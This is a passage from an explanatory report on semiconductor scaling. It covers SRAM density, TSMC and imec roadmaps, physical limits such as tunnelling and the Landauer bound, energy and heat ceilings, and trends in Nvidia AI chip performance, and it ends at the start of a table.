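The cell got 12% shorter but 7% wider, and TSMC lost more than half of the gain from the tighter gate pitch. For N3E, TSMC went back to printing some layers in a single exposure to save money. SemiWiki believes TSMC also relaxed the gate pitch, which would account for the rest.

### How far 2 nm restored it

At 2 nm, TSMC's SRAM density rose to 38.1 million bits per mm². IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports gains of up to 12% for TSMC and 23% for Intel, which reached the same density. TSMC's gain would be 20% if measured against WikiChip Fuse's estimate for N3E. Both companies had just moved to gate-all-around transistors, which let designers adjust the strength of each transistor in the cell without adding or removing a whole fin.

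Sources disagree on whether the SRAM cell itself shrank between 5 nm and N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175 µm² for N2, and van Gerven attributes the same figure to TSMC. IEEE Spectrum and a Chinese technology news report, 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), give 0.021 µm², the same as at 5 nm.

The larger figure, 0.021 µm², fits better. A square millimetre filled with cells of that size would hold 47.6 million bits, so a density of 38.1 million means that cells fill 80% of the area and supporting circuits take the rest. Intel gets the same density from a cell of the same size. If TSMC's cell were 0.0175 µm², cells would fill only 67% of the memory's area, an unusually wasteful design for a paper about record density. The 2 nm gain therefore most likely came from shrinking the circuits around the cells.

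Density also depends on how fast the memory has to be. On the day Intel and TSMC presented their results, the chip-design company Synopsys showed SRAM that matched their density using the older FinFETs but ran at less than half the speed.

A14 should bring the first real reduction in cell size since 2020. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC's paper for the December 2026 IEDM conference describes a cell below 0.017 µm², the smallest yet and a reduction of at least 19%. In its November roadmap presentation in Munich, TSMC promised 48 million bits per mm², 1.28 times the density of N2P, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14*. The two figures are consistent, since cells of that size would fill about 82% of the area. But TSMC won't start volume production until 2028, so SRAM will have taken eight years to become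 about one and a half times as dense.

### Chips that are mostly memory

WikiChip Fuse modelled a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM's share of the die rises from 17.6% at TSMC's 16 nm node to 22.5% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm, because the logic around it shrinks and the SRAM doesn't.

The effect on the whole chip follows from the shares of area. If SRAM covers a fraction s of the original die, logic becomes L times as dense and SRAM M times, then

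density gain = 1 / ((1 − s)/L + s/M)

TSMC's N3E process has 1.6 times the logic density of N5 but the same SRAM density. From N5 to A14, logic density increases by a factor of about 2.4 and SRAM density by about 1.4.

| SRAM's share of the 5 nm die | Gain from N5 to N3E | Gain from N5 to A14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| 30% | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 70% | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| All | 1.0× | 1.4× |

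If a 3 nm wafer costs 35% more than a 5 nm one and yields are equal, moving a chip to N3E makes it cheaper only if SRAM covers less than about 30% of it. A chip that is 70% SRAM would cost about 20% more to make. WikiChip Fuse expected this problem to first affect AI start-ups whose designs keep most of their data in on-chip SRAM.

Chipmakers can get round this by leaving the memory on an older process. AMD does this in some desktop processors by stacking a 7 nm cache die on a 5 nm processor die. Other kinds of memory, such as magnetic MRAM, can be denser than SRAM but are slower or wear out sooner, so WikiChip Fuse suggests they would be useful only as an extra level of cache further from the processor. SRAM may also shrink further. In 2021 imec presented a design for a node beyond 2 nm with about 60 million bits per mm², using forksheet transistors and wiring on both sides of the wafer.

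### The roadmaps

A14 seems to be on schedule. TSMC plans trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. In November 2026, TSMC released a nearly final design kit, the files customers need to start designing chips. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that A14 can run 14% faster than N2P or use 23% less power. The power saving is smaller than in the table mainly because N2P is better than N2.

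Two follow-ups, A13 and A12, are due in 2029. TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area and lets customers keep their designs. The half nodes of the 2000s also shrank existing designs, but by 10% in each dimension, compared with only 3% for A13. A12 adds backside power for AI chips. If TSMC's figure in IT之家's report on the Munich roadmap is right, A12 will be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, a 3 nm process in use today.

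These small steps reflect a change of strategy. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and laptops, where customers want to reuse their designs and will accept modest gains. It plans a bigger step every two years for AI and other high-performance chips. Samsung expects a third version of its 2 nm process in 2027–28 and a 1.4 nm process in 2029, according to 권.

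imec's roadmap goes furthest. Its planned cell sizes would make a simple logic gate 3.25 times as dense at the A3 generation, due around 2038, as in today's 2 nm generation. That is 1.7 doublings in about 12 or 13 years, or one every seven to eight years. So even with stacked transistors, imec's plan has density growing no faster than it has since 2020.

The 2020 edition of IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) was more optimistic. For 2028 it projected a gate pitch of 40 nm and a metal pitch of 16 nm. imec doesn't expect wires that close together before the late 2030s.

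### How accurate have roadmaps been?

The best-known test of long-range forecasting is the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a shared plan in which the world's chipmakers forecast the next 15 years.

| Quantity | 2001 forecast for 2016 | What chipmakers had by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal half-pitch | 22 nm | About 22 nm (TSMC's 10 nm process) |
| Gate length | 9 nm | About 20 nm (Intel's 14 nm process) |
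| Clock speed | 28.8 GHz | A little over 4 GHz |

The roadmap's forecast for wiring was almost exactly right, which made it a good guide to density. Its forecast for clock speed was close at first, at 4.0 GHz for 2004, when the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz, but ended up nearly seven times too high. The forecasters had assumed that supply voltage would fall to 0.4 volts by 2016, which would have kept fast chips cool enough. In desktop processors, voltage stopped falling at more than twice that level, and leakage kept gates from getting much shorter.

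More recent roadmaps have also been wrong about some dimensions. The 2020 IRDS projected a larger metal pitch at 5 nm than was achieved. Its projection of a 45 nm gate pitch for the 3 nm generation in 2022 matches N3 exactly. For 2025, it projected a gate pitch of 42 nm and a metal pitch of 20 nm, but imec's figures for the actual 2 nm generation are 48 nm and 22 nm. The product of the two pitches is therefore 26% larger than projected.

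imec's dates have slipped almost as fast as time has passed. In 2022 its roadmap had A7 in 2030 and A3 in 2034. By 2026 it had moved them to 2033 and 2038, so A3 was as far away as it had been four years earlier.

Company targets for the next few years are more reliable, at least at TSMC. In June 2022, TSMC promised that N2 would arrive in the second half of 2025 with 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power than N3E, and more than 1.1 times the density. It met those targets on time, though the density target was easy to meet by historical standards. N3 had gone less well. SemiWiki considered it at least six months late, and it fell short of the 20% gain in SRAM density that TSMC had originally forecast. TSMC has also moved A16 from 2026 to 2027 on its public roadmap. Kevin Zhang, the executive who presented the roadmap, said that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the new date reflected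 customers' plans.

TSMC's rivals have missed their targets by more. In 2021 Intel promised five new processes in four years. It began production on 18A in 2025, roughly as planned, but it cancelled the preceding process, 20A, and had TSMC make the main chips intended for it. Samsung has delayed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029. TSMC's forecasts are fairly reliable two or three years out, but any company's dates in the 2030s should probably be pushed back a few years.

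### Dead or alive?

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Moore's law was dead. He meant that chips no longer offered twice the performance at the same cost, or the same performance at half the cost, every year and a half. His definition combines cost per transistor with speed, and it uses the 18-month period that Moore said he never gave.

By that definition he was right, and had been for years. But Nvidia had just announced new graphics cards, and customers were complaining about the prices. Huang blamed the cost of wafers, which had gone up, though Nvidia's profit margins also contribute to the price. He also had a longer-standing reason to say it, because if ordinary processors stop improving, buyers who want more computing have to turn to the specialised chips and software that Nvidia sells.

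Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, replied within a week that the law was alive and would stay so for at least another decade. Intel was trying to win outside customers for its factories, and Congress had just approved large subsidies for American chipmaking. Intel was asking for tens of billions of dollars to build new nodes, so it had a strong incentive to say they were still worth building.

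Gelsinger was also counting something different, the number of transistors in a package. He aimed to raise it from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030, a doubling every 2.4 years. A package can hold many dies, so a company can meet this goal by using more silicon, even if density barely improves. Nvidia's own products easily exceeded that rate, going from 80 billion transistors in the H100 of 2022 to 208 billion in the B200 of 2024, mainly because the B200 has two large dies instead of one. However, Intel's published definition of the law includes a "minimal rise in cost", and twice the silicon costs about twice as much.

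SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm with less commercial interest in the question, also picked one version of the law. In December 2022 it declared the law dead "in economic terms", arguing that shrinking transistors had finally started to cost more. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and competes with Intel, has mostly stayed out of the argument. Zhang told an interviewer in 2024 that he didn't care whether the law was alive or dead as long as TSMC could keep improving its technology.

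Gelsinger conceded in December 2023 that the golden era of Moore's law was over and that doubling now took closer to three years. Logic density at TSMC has grown at about half that rate since 2020.

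## What are the physical limits?

Silicon transistors have little room left to shrink sideways. The gates of the newest ones are 14 to 19 nm long, and below about 8 nm electrons start to pass through a channel that should be off. Energy efficiency has more room to improve. The most detailed estimate of the ceiling for conventional chips is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Stacking transistors avoids part of the size limit, but it makes heat harder to remove.

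### Tunnelling through the channel

Most of the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor comes from electrons with enough thermal energy to cross the barrier between source and drain. Electrons can also tunnel through that barrier, which is about as wide as the gate is long, and the chance of this rises steeply as it gets narrower. For a barrier of constant height, the probability is roughly

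P = e^(−2L√(2mE)/ħ)

where L is the barrier's width, E is its height, m is the electron's effective mass (how heavy it behaves inside the crystal) and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

At room temperature, an electron has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of crossing over a silicon barrier 0.3 electronvolts high (the energy an electron gains from 0.3 volts), whatever the barrier's width. Tunnelling through the barrier is much rarer in a long channel, but it becomes about eleven times more likely for each nanometre the channel is shortened, and it overtakes this thermal leakage at about 4.7 nm.

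The drain's voltage increases the minimum channel length in real transistors, because it lowers the far side of the barrier and leaves electrons less of it to tunnel through. An older estimate that ignored this effect put the shortest possible silicon channel at 1.2 nm. Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020) included it in *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* and calculated a minimum of between 2.4 and about 4 nm. The practical minimum is longer still, because their calculation only requires the barrier to stop half of the electrons, which is too few for a usable switch.

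Strikha and colleagues also cite simulations of silicon nanowires that give a better idea of the practical limit. With a 12 nm gate, almost all the leakage goes over the barrier. At 10 nm a few electrons tunnel through it, and at 7 nm a significant share do. At 5 nm the barrier is so easy to penetrate that changing its height no longer controls the current. The exact length at which tunnelling dominates depends on the transistor's design. *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, an earlier modelling study, found that it could dominate in some transistors with channels of around 10 nm.

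Heavier particles tunnel less, so making electrons behave as if they were heavier might be a partial remedy. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, simulated transistors in which straining the crystal, or running the current through it in a different direction, had this effect. Heavier electrons usually carry less current, but with gates shorter than 8 nm the reduced tunnelling could more than make up for that loss.

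Researchers announced laboratory transistors with channels 6 nm long in 2002 and 3 nm long in 2003, but neither length has reached production.

### How much room is left sideways?

The imec test transistors in *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (2026) have gates about 19 nm long, measured from microscope images. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) lists the IEEE roadmap's gate-length targets as 14 nm for 2025 and 12 nm for both 2031 and 2037.

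| Gate length | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 19 nm | imec's test transistors |
| 14 nm | IEEE roadmap target for 2025 |
| 12 nm | IEEE roadmap target for 2031 and 2037 |
| About 12 nm | Shortest workable gate on a 4.5 nm silicon sheet, in simulations by Xi and colleagues |
| 7–8 nm | Tunnelling becomes a serious source of leakage in silicon |
| About 4 nm | Shortest workable gate on a single layer of molybdenum disulphide, in the same simulations |
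| 2.4–4 nm | Floor calculated by Strikha and colleagues |

The roadmap therefore stops before tunnelling matters much, because the gate loses control of the channel first.

Shortening the gate would not raise density much. In imec's test transistors, the gate takes up 19 nm of the 48 nm gate pitch, and the contact and two spacers take up the other 29 nm. Cutting the gate to 12 nm would reduce the pitch to 41 nm and raise density by a factor of 1.17. Even a gate of zero length would raise it by a factor of only 1.66. Intel's research transistors with 6 nm gates still had a pitch of 45 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest, which leaves 39 nm for everything else.

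Transistor gate lengths are getting close to the size of atoms. *Silicon Quantum Electronics* (2012) illustrates a 4 nm channel with fewer than ten silicon atoms along its length. But density depends on pitch, and a 48 nm pitch spans nearly 90 repeats of the silicon crystal. The obstacle to shrinking the pitch is fitting in contacts that conduct well and spacers that insulate well.

The gate pitch is now 48 nm, and imec's researchers think 36 nm is the smallest possible. The wiring pitch is now 22 nm, and the tightest on the roadmap is 16.7 nm. Reaching both targets would raise density by a factor of about 1.8, so finer pitches alone would not quite double it.

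Stacking adds transistors without shrinking their horizontal dimensions. Xi and colleagues note that stacking n-type and p-type transistors, as CFETs do, can in principle double density by itself. Tunnelling still limits how far the gates on each level can shrink, but it doesn't limit the number of levels.

### When a channel holds one dopant atom

Smaller transistors are also harder to make identical. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) explains that dopant atoms, like the photons in lithography, land at random, so their number typically varies by the square root of the average. This variation is 1% for a channel with 10,000 atoms and 10% for one with 100, and it shifts the threshold voltage.

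When a typical channel was still several micrometres long, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) of the California Institute of Technology foresaw the problem of random doping. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, they calculated how many dopant atoms each transistor on a million-transistor chip would need for them to be 80% certain that random doping would not shift any transistor's threshold by more than about 20%. The critical part of each transistor needed an average of about 170. Their smallest design, with a channel 150 nm long, had about that many.

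The channel in imec's test transistor measures 19 × 17 × 6.5 nm. At the doping of that 1972 design, it would contain 0.84 dopant atoms on average. About 43% of the transistors would have none, 36% would have one and 21% would have more. That variation would be intolerable, because one arsenic atom can drastically change a small transistor's leakage at room temperature, as *Single donor ionization energies in a nanoscale CMOS channel* (Pierre and Wacquez, 2010) found.

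Manufacturers avoided the problem by leaving the channel undoped. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) describes this approach for gates shorter than 100 nm. Dopants had set the threshold voltage and kept the drain's field away from the source. In modern transistors, the gate metal sets the threshold voltage, and the thin fin or sheet limits the reach of the drain's field.

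The source and drain still need dopants, and the random positions of those atoms blur the ends of the channel. Rough gate edges cause similar variation, which also matters more as gates shrink. An error of 1 nm is 1% of a 100 nm gate but 8% of a 12 nm one.

### The least energy a switch can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

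kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, and they gain it as heat. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues derived the same number differently in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003). They modelled a switch as an electron in one of two wells separated by a barrier. Heat carries the electron over a barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT). This probability is one half when E = kT ln 2. At that limit, the electron is equally likely to be in either well, so its position gives no information about the switch's state.

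Reliable switching takes much more energy than Landauer's bound. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, each with a billion chances a second to flip by accident, and is allowed one such error a year. The probability of an error per chance must then be about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which requires an energy barrier of 63 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 90 times Landauer's bound. Error correction would allow a lower barrier, but its extra circuits would also use energy.

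Once the energy barrier in a switch is narrower than about 5 nm, electrons can tunnel through it as well as cross over the top. Zhirnov and colleagues found that the barrier must then be higher to compensate, so making the switch even smaller raises the minimum energy it needs.

### An energy ceiling for conventional chips

A calculation uses energy in many switches and in the wires between them. Ho and colleagues tried to add up this energy for an ideal conventional processor. They considered floating-point operations on four-bit numbers, because short numbers need fewer transistors, and gave a range for each quantity.

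| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates for reliable switching |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier, then the same circuit with overheads |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's value is the top of the range |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 to 38 nm |
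| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Experimental low-voltage circuits, then the IEEE roadmap |

**Switching.** A simple four-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or about 300 transistors after some trimming. Typically around a tenth switch at a time, which gives a lower estimate of 30 transistors switching per operation. The upper estimate of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits and other overheads, and that they all switch. Multiplying these estimates by the energy per switch gives the energy per operation, which implies a ceiling of between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

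**Wires.** Charging a wire takes energy equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared, and the model assumes one wire for every transistor that switches. The ranges in the table give a ceiling of between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but its later discussion uses about 10¹⁹ for the upper end.)

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final model. Using a published figure for FinFETs, they calculated that 80 billion transistors would leak about 0.01 watts in total. That is very low for a fast processor, since designers accept some leakage in return for speed.

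The model then randomly sampled these ranges many times and added the energy for switching and wires. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which is about 207 times fewer.

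If efficiency has improved by 40% a year since the H100 came out in 2022, a 2026 chip is 3.8 times as efficient as the H100, and the remaining gap is a factor of about 54. The next table shows how long it would take to close that gap at the same pace.

| Ceiling | Gap for the H100 | Gap for a 2026 chip | Years left after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 41× | 11× | 7 |
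| Geometric mean | 207× | 54× | 12 |
| One standard deviation above | 1,040× | 270× | 17 |

So the central estimate allows 40% a year until about 2038. In practice, progress would probably slow down well before chips reached the ceiling.

On recent Nvidia chips, halving the length of the numbers has roughly doubled the speed, while under the square rule it should quadruple. A chip that follows this pattern is four times as efficient at four bits as at sixteen, rather than sixteen times. Its gap to the four-bit ceiling is therefore four times as large as under the square rule, which would add about four years to the time needed to close it.

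Other assumptions look too generous. A gate pitch of 2.5 nm is impossible if tunnelling prevents silicon gates from shrinking below several nanometres. Holding the pitch at 36 nm would, by a rough calculation, halve the ceiling. The lowest voltage is also doubtful. A transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold at room temperature, so with a 0.1-volt supply the "on" current could be at most 46 times the "off" current, and leakage would no longer be negligible. In the IEEE roadmap, the voltage falls only from 0.65 to 0.6 volts by 2031, which saves about 15% of the energy.

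The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get, since electricity would still cost money even if chips were free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity runs about 5 × 10¹⁹ sixteen-bit operations on an H100. At the central ceiling, it would run about 10²².

### What the energy ceiling leaves out

The estimate assumes digital chips that work near room temperature, keep memory separate from logic and discard the energy stored in their wires. A chip that departs from any of these assumptions could in principle beat the estimate.

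**Reversible logic** raises and lowers the voltage on a wire gradually and returns most of the stored energy to the power supply. An ordinary circuit charges the wire and then drains it to ground, which turns all the stored energy into heat. Switching ten times more slowly cuts the loss to about a tenth, so a chip that does this needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second. To get below Landauer's bound, the chip must also avoid erasing anything, so it keeps its intermediate results until it has copied the answer and then runs the calculation backwards.

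*Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (Lent, Liu and Lu, 2006) used this approach to dispute the limit proposed by Zhirnov and colleagues, but its evidence came from calculations about single-molecule switches. Conventional silicon chips would need a substantial redesign to operate reversibly, because signals have to arrive in step even when they take different paths. Ho and colleagues consider this very hard to do in digital chips.

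**Cooling** a chip lowers kT and therefore Landauer's bound, but refrigeration takes energy. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the bound is 3.9 times lower than at 300 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, so the total energy is 3.9 times what the chip uses, which exactly cancels the saving. Zhirnov and colleagues found that cooling very small switches increases total energy use, because it does not reduce tunnelling. Today's chips operate far above the bound, and cooling them with an ideal refrigerator would save energy if it let them run at less than about half the voltage. With real refrigerators, the voltage would have to fall further.

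**Other kinds of device** have made more progress towards products. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) surveys chips inspired by the brain, some of which calculate inside the memory itself. In its comparison, the H100 performs 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt. Intel's Loihi 2 reaches about 15 trillion, and IBM's HERMES, which stores numbers in a material that changes its crystal structure, reaches up to 9.8 trillion at low precision. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different kinds of operation, but none of these chips is close to 200 times as efficient as the H100. They are also hard to program, and variation between memory cells is a problem for the analogue ones.

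Katti and colleagues estimate that conventional chips need at least about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, a figure they partly attribute to Ho and colleagues. Their table lists the H100 at 177 femtojoules, which would leave room for less than a twofold improvement. But the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated is equivalent to about 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and 3.4 for a sixteen-bit one. Abandoning conventional chips is therefore much less urgent than Katti and colleagues suggest in their survey.

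### Getting the heat out

The H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a die of 814 mm², or 86 watts per square centimetre. The 2001 industry roadmap projected 93 watts per square centimetre for 2016 and listed it among the problems with no known solution. Liquid cooling can remove far more. Zhirnov and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through tiny channels in the silicon, and an estimated limit of about 1,000. They thought several hundred was achievable in a real chip, where the heat is concentrated in hot spots.

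A chip can reach the limits on size and speed only if its heat can be removed. Zhirnov and colleagues calculated that a chip covered with switches of the smallest size and lowest energy that physics allows, all running at top speed, would give off several million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 for the surface of the sun. They concluded that chipmakers would have to choose between higher density and higher speed.

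Stacking makes the choice harder because all the heat has to leave through the same area. Two layers that each produced as much heat as an H100 would give off 172 watts per square centimetre, and nine would give off about 770, close to the experimental record. The layers also heat one another. If heat leaves only through the top, heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones, so the temperature difference across the stack grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

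The two transistors in a CFET are so close together that they stay at nearly the same temperature. The main problem is the extra heat per square centimetre. Shilov reports that imec expects CFETs and stacked dies to worsen hot spots, and plans to combine better cooling with temperature sensors spread across the chip.

Using less energy per operation would directly ease the heat problem. If chips reached the central energy ceiling and cooling also reached 790 watts per square centimetre, each square centimetre of chip could do about 1,900 times as much arithmetic as a square centimetre of the H100 (207 × 9.2).

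### The record of predicted limits

Engineers have predicted an end to transistor shrinking for more than fifty years. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated in 1972 that a transistor running at 2 volts needed a channel at least 240 nm long, and that the extreme minimum was about 150 nm. In a shorter channel, the regions around the source and drain that are empty of mobile charge would meet, and current would flow regardless of the gate voltage. Heavier doping would keep those regions apart, but switching the transistor on would then require a stronger field, which could destroy the gate insulator. These constraints limited chips to 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, a density Hoeneisen and Mead expected the industry to reach within a decade.

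Chips passed 100 million transistors in about 2004, and the count kept rising. Hoeneisen and Mead had assumed that the oxide insulator could not be thinner than 5 nm, because electrons would tunnel through it. Chipmakers accepted some tunnelling and thinned the oxide to 1.2 nm, then changed the insulating material and later the shape of the transistor. Hoeneisen and Mead had warned that their analysis covered only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide. They also gave a more basic limit, a channel length of about 20 nm, at which the depletion regions around the source and drain would meet even with no voltage applied. The gates of flat transistors stopped shrinking at around 25 nm, close to that limit.

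Predictions about lithography did worse. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces forecasts of the end of optical lithography back to 1977, when experts put its limit at about 1.4 micrometres. Gordon Moore told Gibbs that the conventional wisdom had once put the limit at 1 micrometre. A 1980 conference talk cited in *Variation in 45nm and Implications for 32nm and Beyond* (Kuhn, 2009) put it at 400 nm. *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (Physics Today, 1991) predicted that chips with features much below 250 nm would probably need soft X-rays.

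The 1977 figure came from the correct resolution formula, which engineers still use, but all three inputs were wrong. The table compares them with the values immersion machines later achieved and shows how much EUV can still improve.

| | Assumed in 1977 | Immersion machines | High-NA EUV | Limit for EUV in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nm | 193 nm | 13.5 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 1 |
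| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Smallest feature | 1,440 nm | 43 nm | 7.4 nm | 3.4 nm |

Experts had ruled out bigger lenses because chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With the values the experts used, that capped the numerical aperture at 0.167. Then chipmakers learned to work with a shallower focus, lens makers improved their designs, and new resists lowered k₁. Henderson argued that the experts had mistaken the habits of the time for laws of nature. The mistake was expensive, since IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Pease, an engineer who reviewed the failed alternatives, thought a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one.

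Some predictions have held. The choice between density and speed that Zhirnov and colleagues predicted came within two years, when clock speeds levelled off. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* summarises a white paper for the IEEE roadmap, which predicted that shrinking the gate pitch, wiring pitch and cell height together would keep making dies cheaper only until about 2024. Gate pitch has not fallen since TSMC's 3 nm process, and transistors have probably become more expensive since then. In 2005, *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* quoted Moore as expecting a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years, which was also reasonable if he meant a limit on the length of a silicon gate.

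Today's limits depend on quantities that engineers have less room to change than those behind the earlier limits that failed. The 1977 forecast was 33 times too pessimistic. For EUV, the largest possible numerical aperture and the lowest possible k₁ would together improve resolution over High-NA by a factor of only 2.2, so a single exposure can't get much finer without a shorter wavelength. Tunnelling depends on the electron's mass and the height of the barrier, which engineers can change only modestly in silicon.

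The energy ceiling is less certain. Landauer's bound is a law of thermodynamics, but chips use far more energy than that minimum, and the ceiling depends mostly on guesses about voltages, wire lengths and the number of transistors in a multiplier. Those guesses are much closer to the lens sizes of 1977 than to laws of physics, and actual designs could turn out better or worse than guessed.

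## How much do AI chips owe to smaller transistors?

AI chips have sped up far more than smaller transistors alone can explain. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credits manufacturing with only a factor of 2.5 in a thousandfold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from shorter number formats and from circuits designed for neural networks. His estimate probably gives manufacturing too little credit, and it fits the latest chips poorly. Since 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic has risen only about as much as their transistor count.

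### How fast AI chips have improved

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which suits the many small cores of a GPU. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity.

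| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power rating | 5% | 15 years |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its main memory. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs rarely reach. The price and power rating of each year's best chip rose faster than those of other chips. Its price rose by 23% a year, and its power rating went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

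Epoch AI's earlier estimate was much lower. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) put the growth of 16-bit performance at 36% a year, using data on over 170 AI chips from several companies. Part of the difference comes from including chips that few AI developers use. The bigger reason is probably that the two studies count tensor cores differently. These circuits, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiply whole matrices at once. Rahman tracked ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and counted tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to the tensor-core figure as soon as a chip had one, because both kinds of circuit share the same limited space.

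They also used 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Their curve therefore includes two one-off jumps, to 16-bit numbers and to tensor cores, which together raised performance roughly tenfold. Over 18 years, the gap between 62% and 36% a year compounds to a factor of about 24, so the jumps could account for most of the gap. Epoch AI's latest figure, from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), is close to the higher estimate, with growth of about 1.6 times a year since 2015, or a doubling every year and a half.

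Buyers care more about price-performance, the speed they get per dollar. Epoch AI now estimates it by adding up the processing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It calculates processing power by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as the same processing power. By this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

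The 49% rate is faster than the older trend. Epoch AI earlier studied 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, a rise of about 33% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, without adjusting for inflation. The 49% figure depends heavily on one new generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell. Price-performance barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data with one large jump aren't enough to establish a long-run rate.

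Estimates of how quickly energy efficiency improves conflict. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with the 40% in its title. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. The lower rate fits recent chips better. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, or 32% more each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar 34% a year for whole machines, nearly all of it from better chips.

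### Dally's thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk, compared Nvidia's K20X of 2012 with its H100. The K20X could do about 4 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion, each using the number format that suited it best. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Doublings | K20X to B200 |
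|---|---|---|---|
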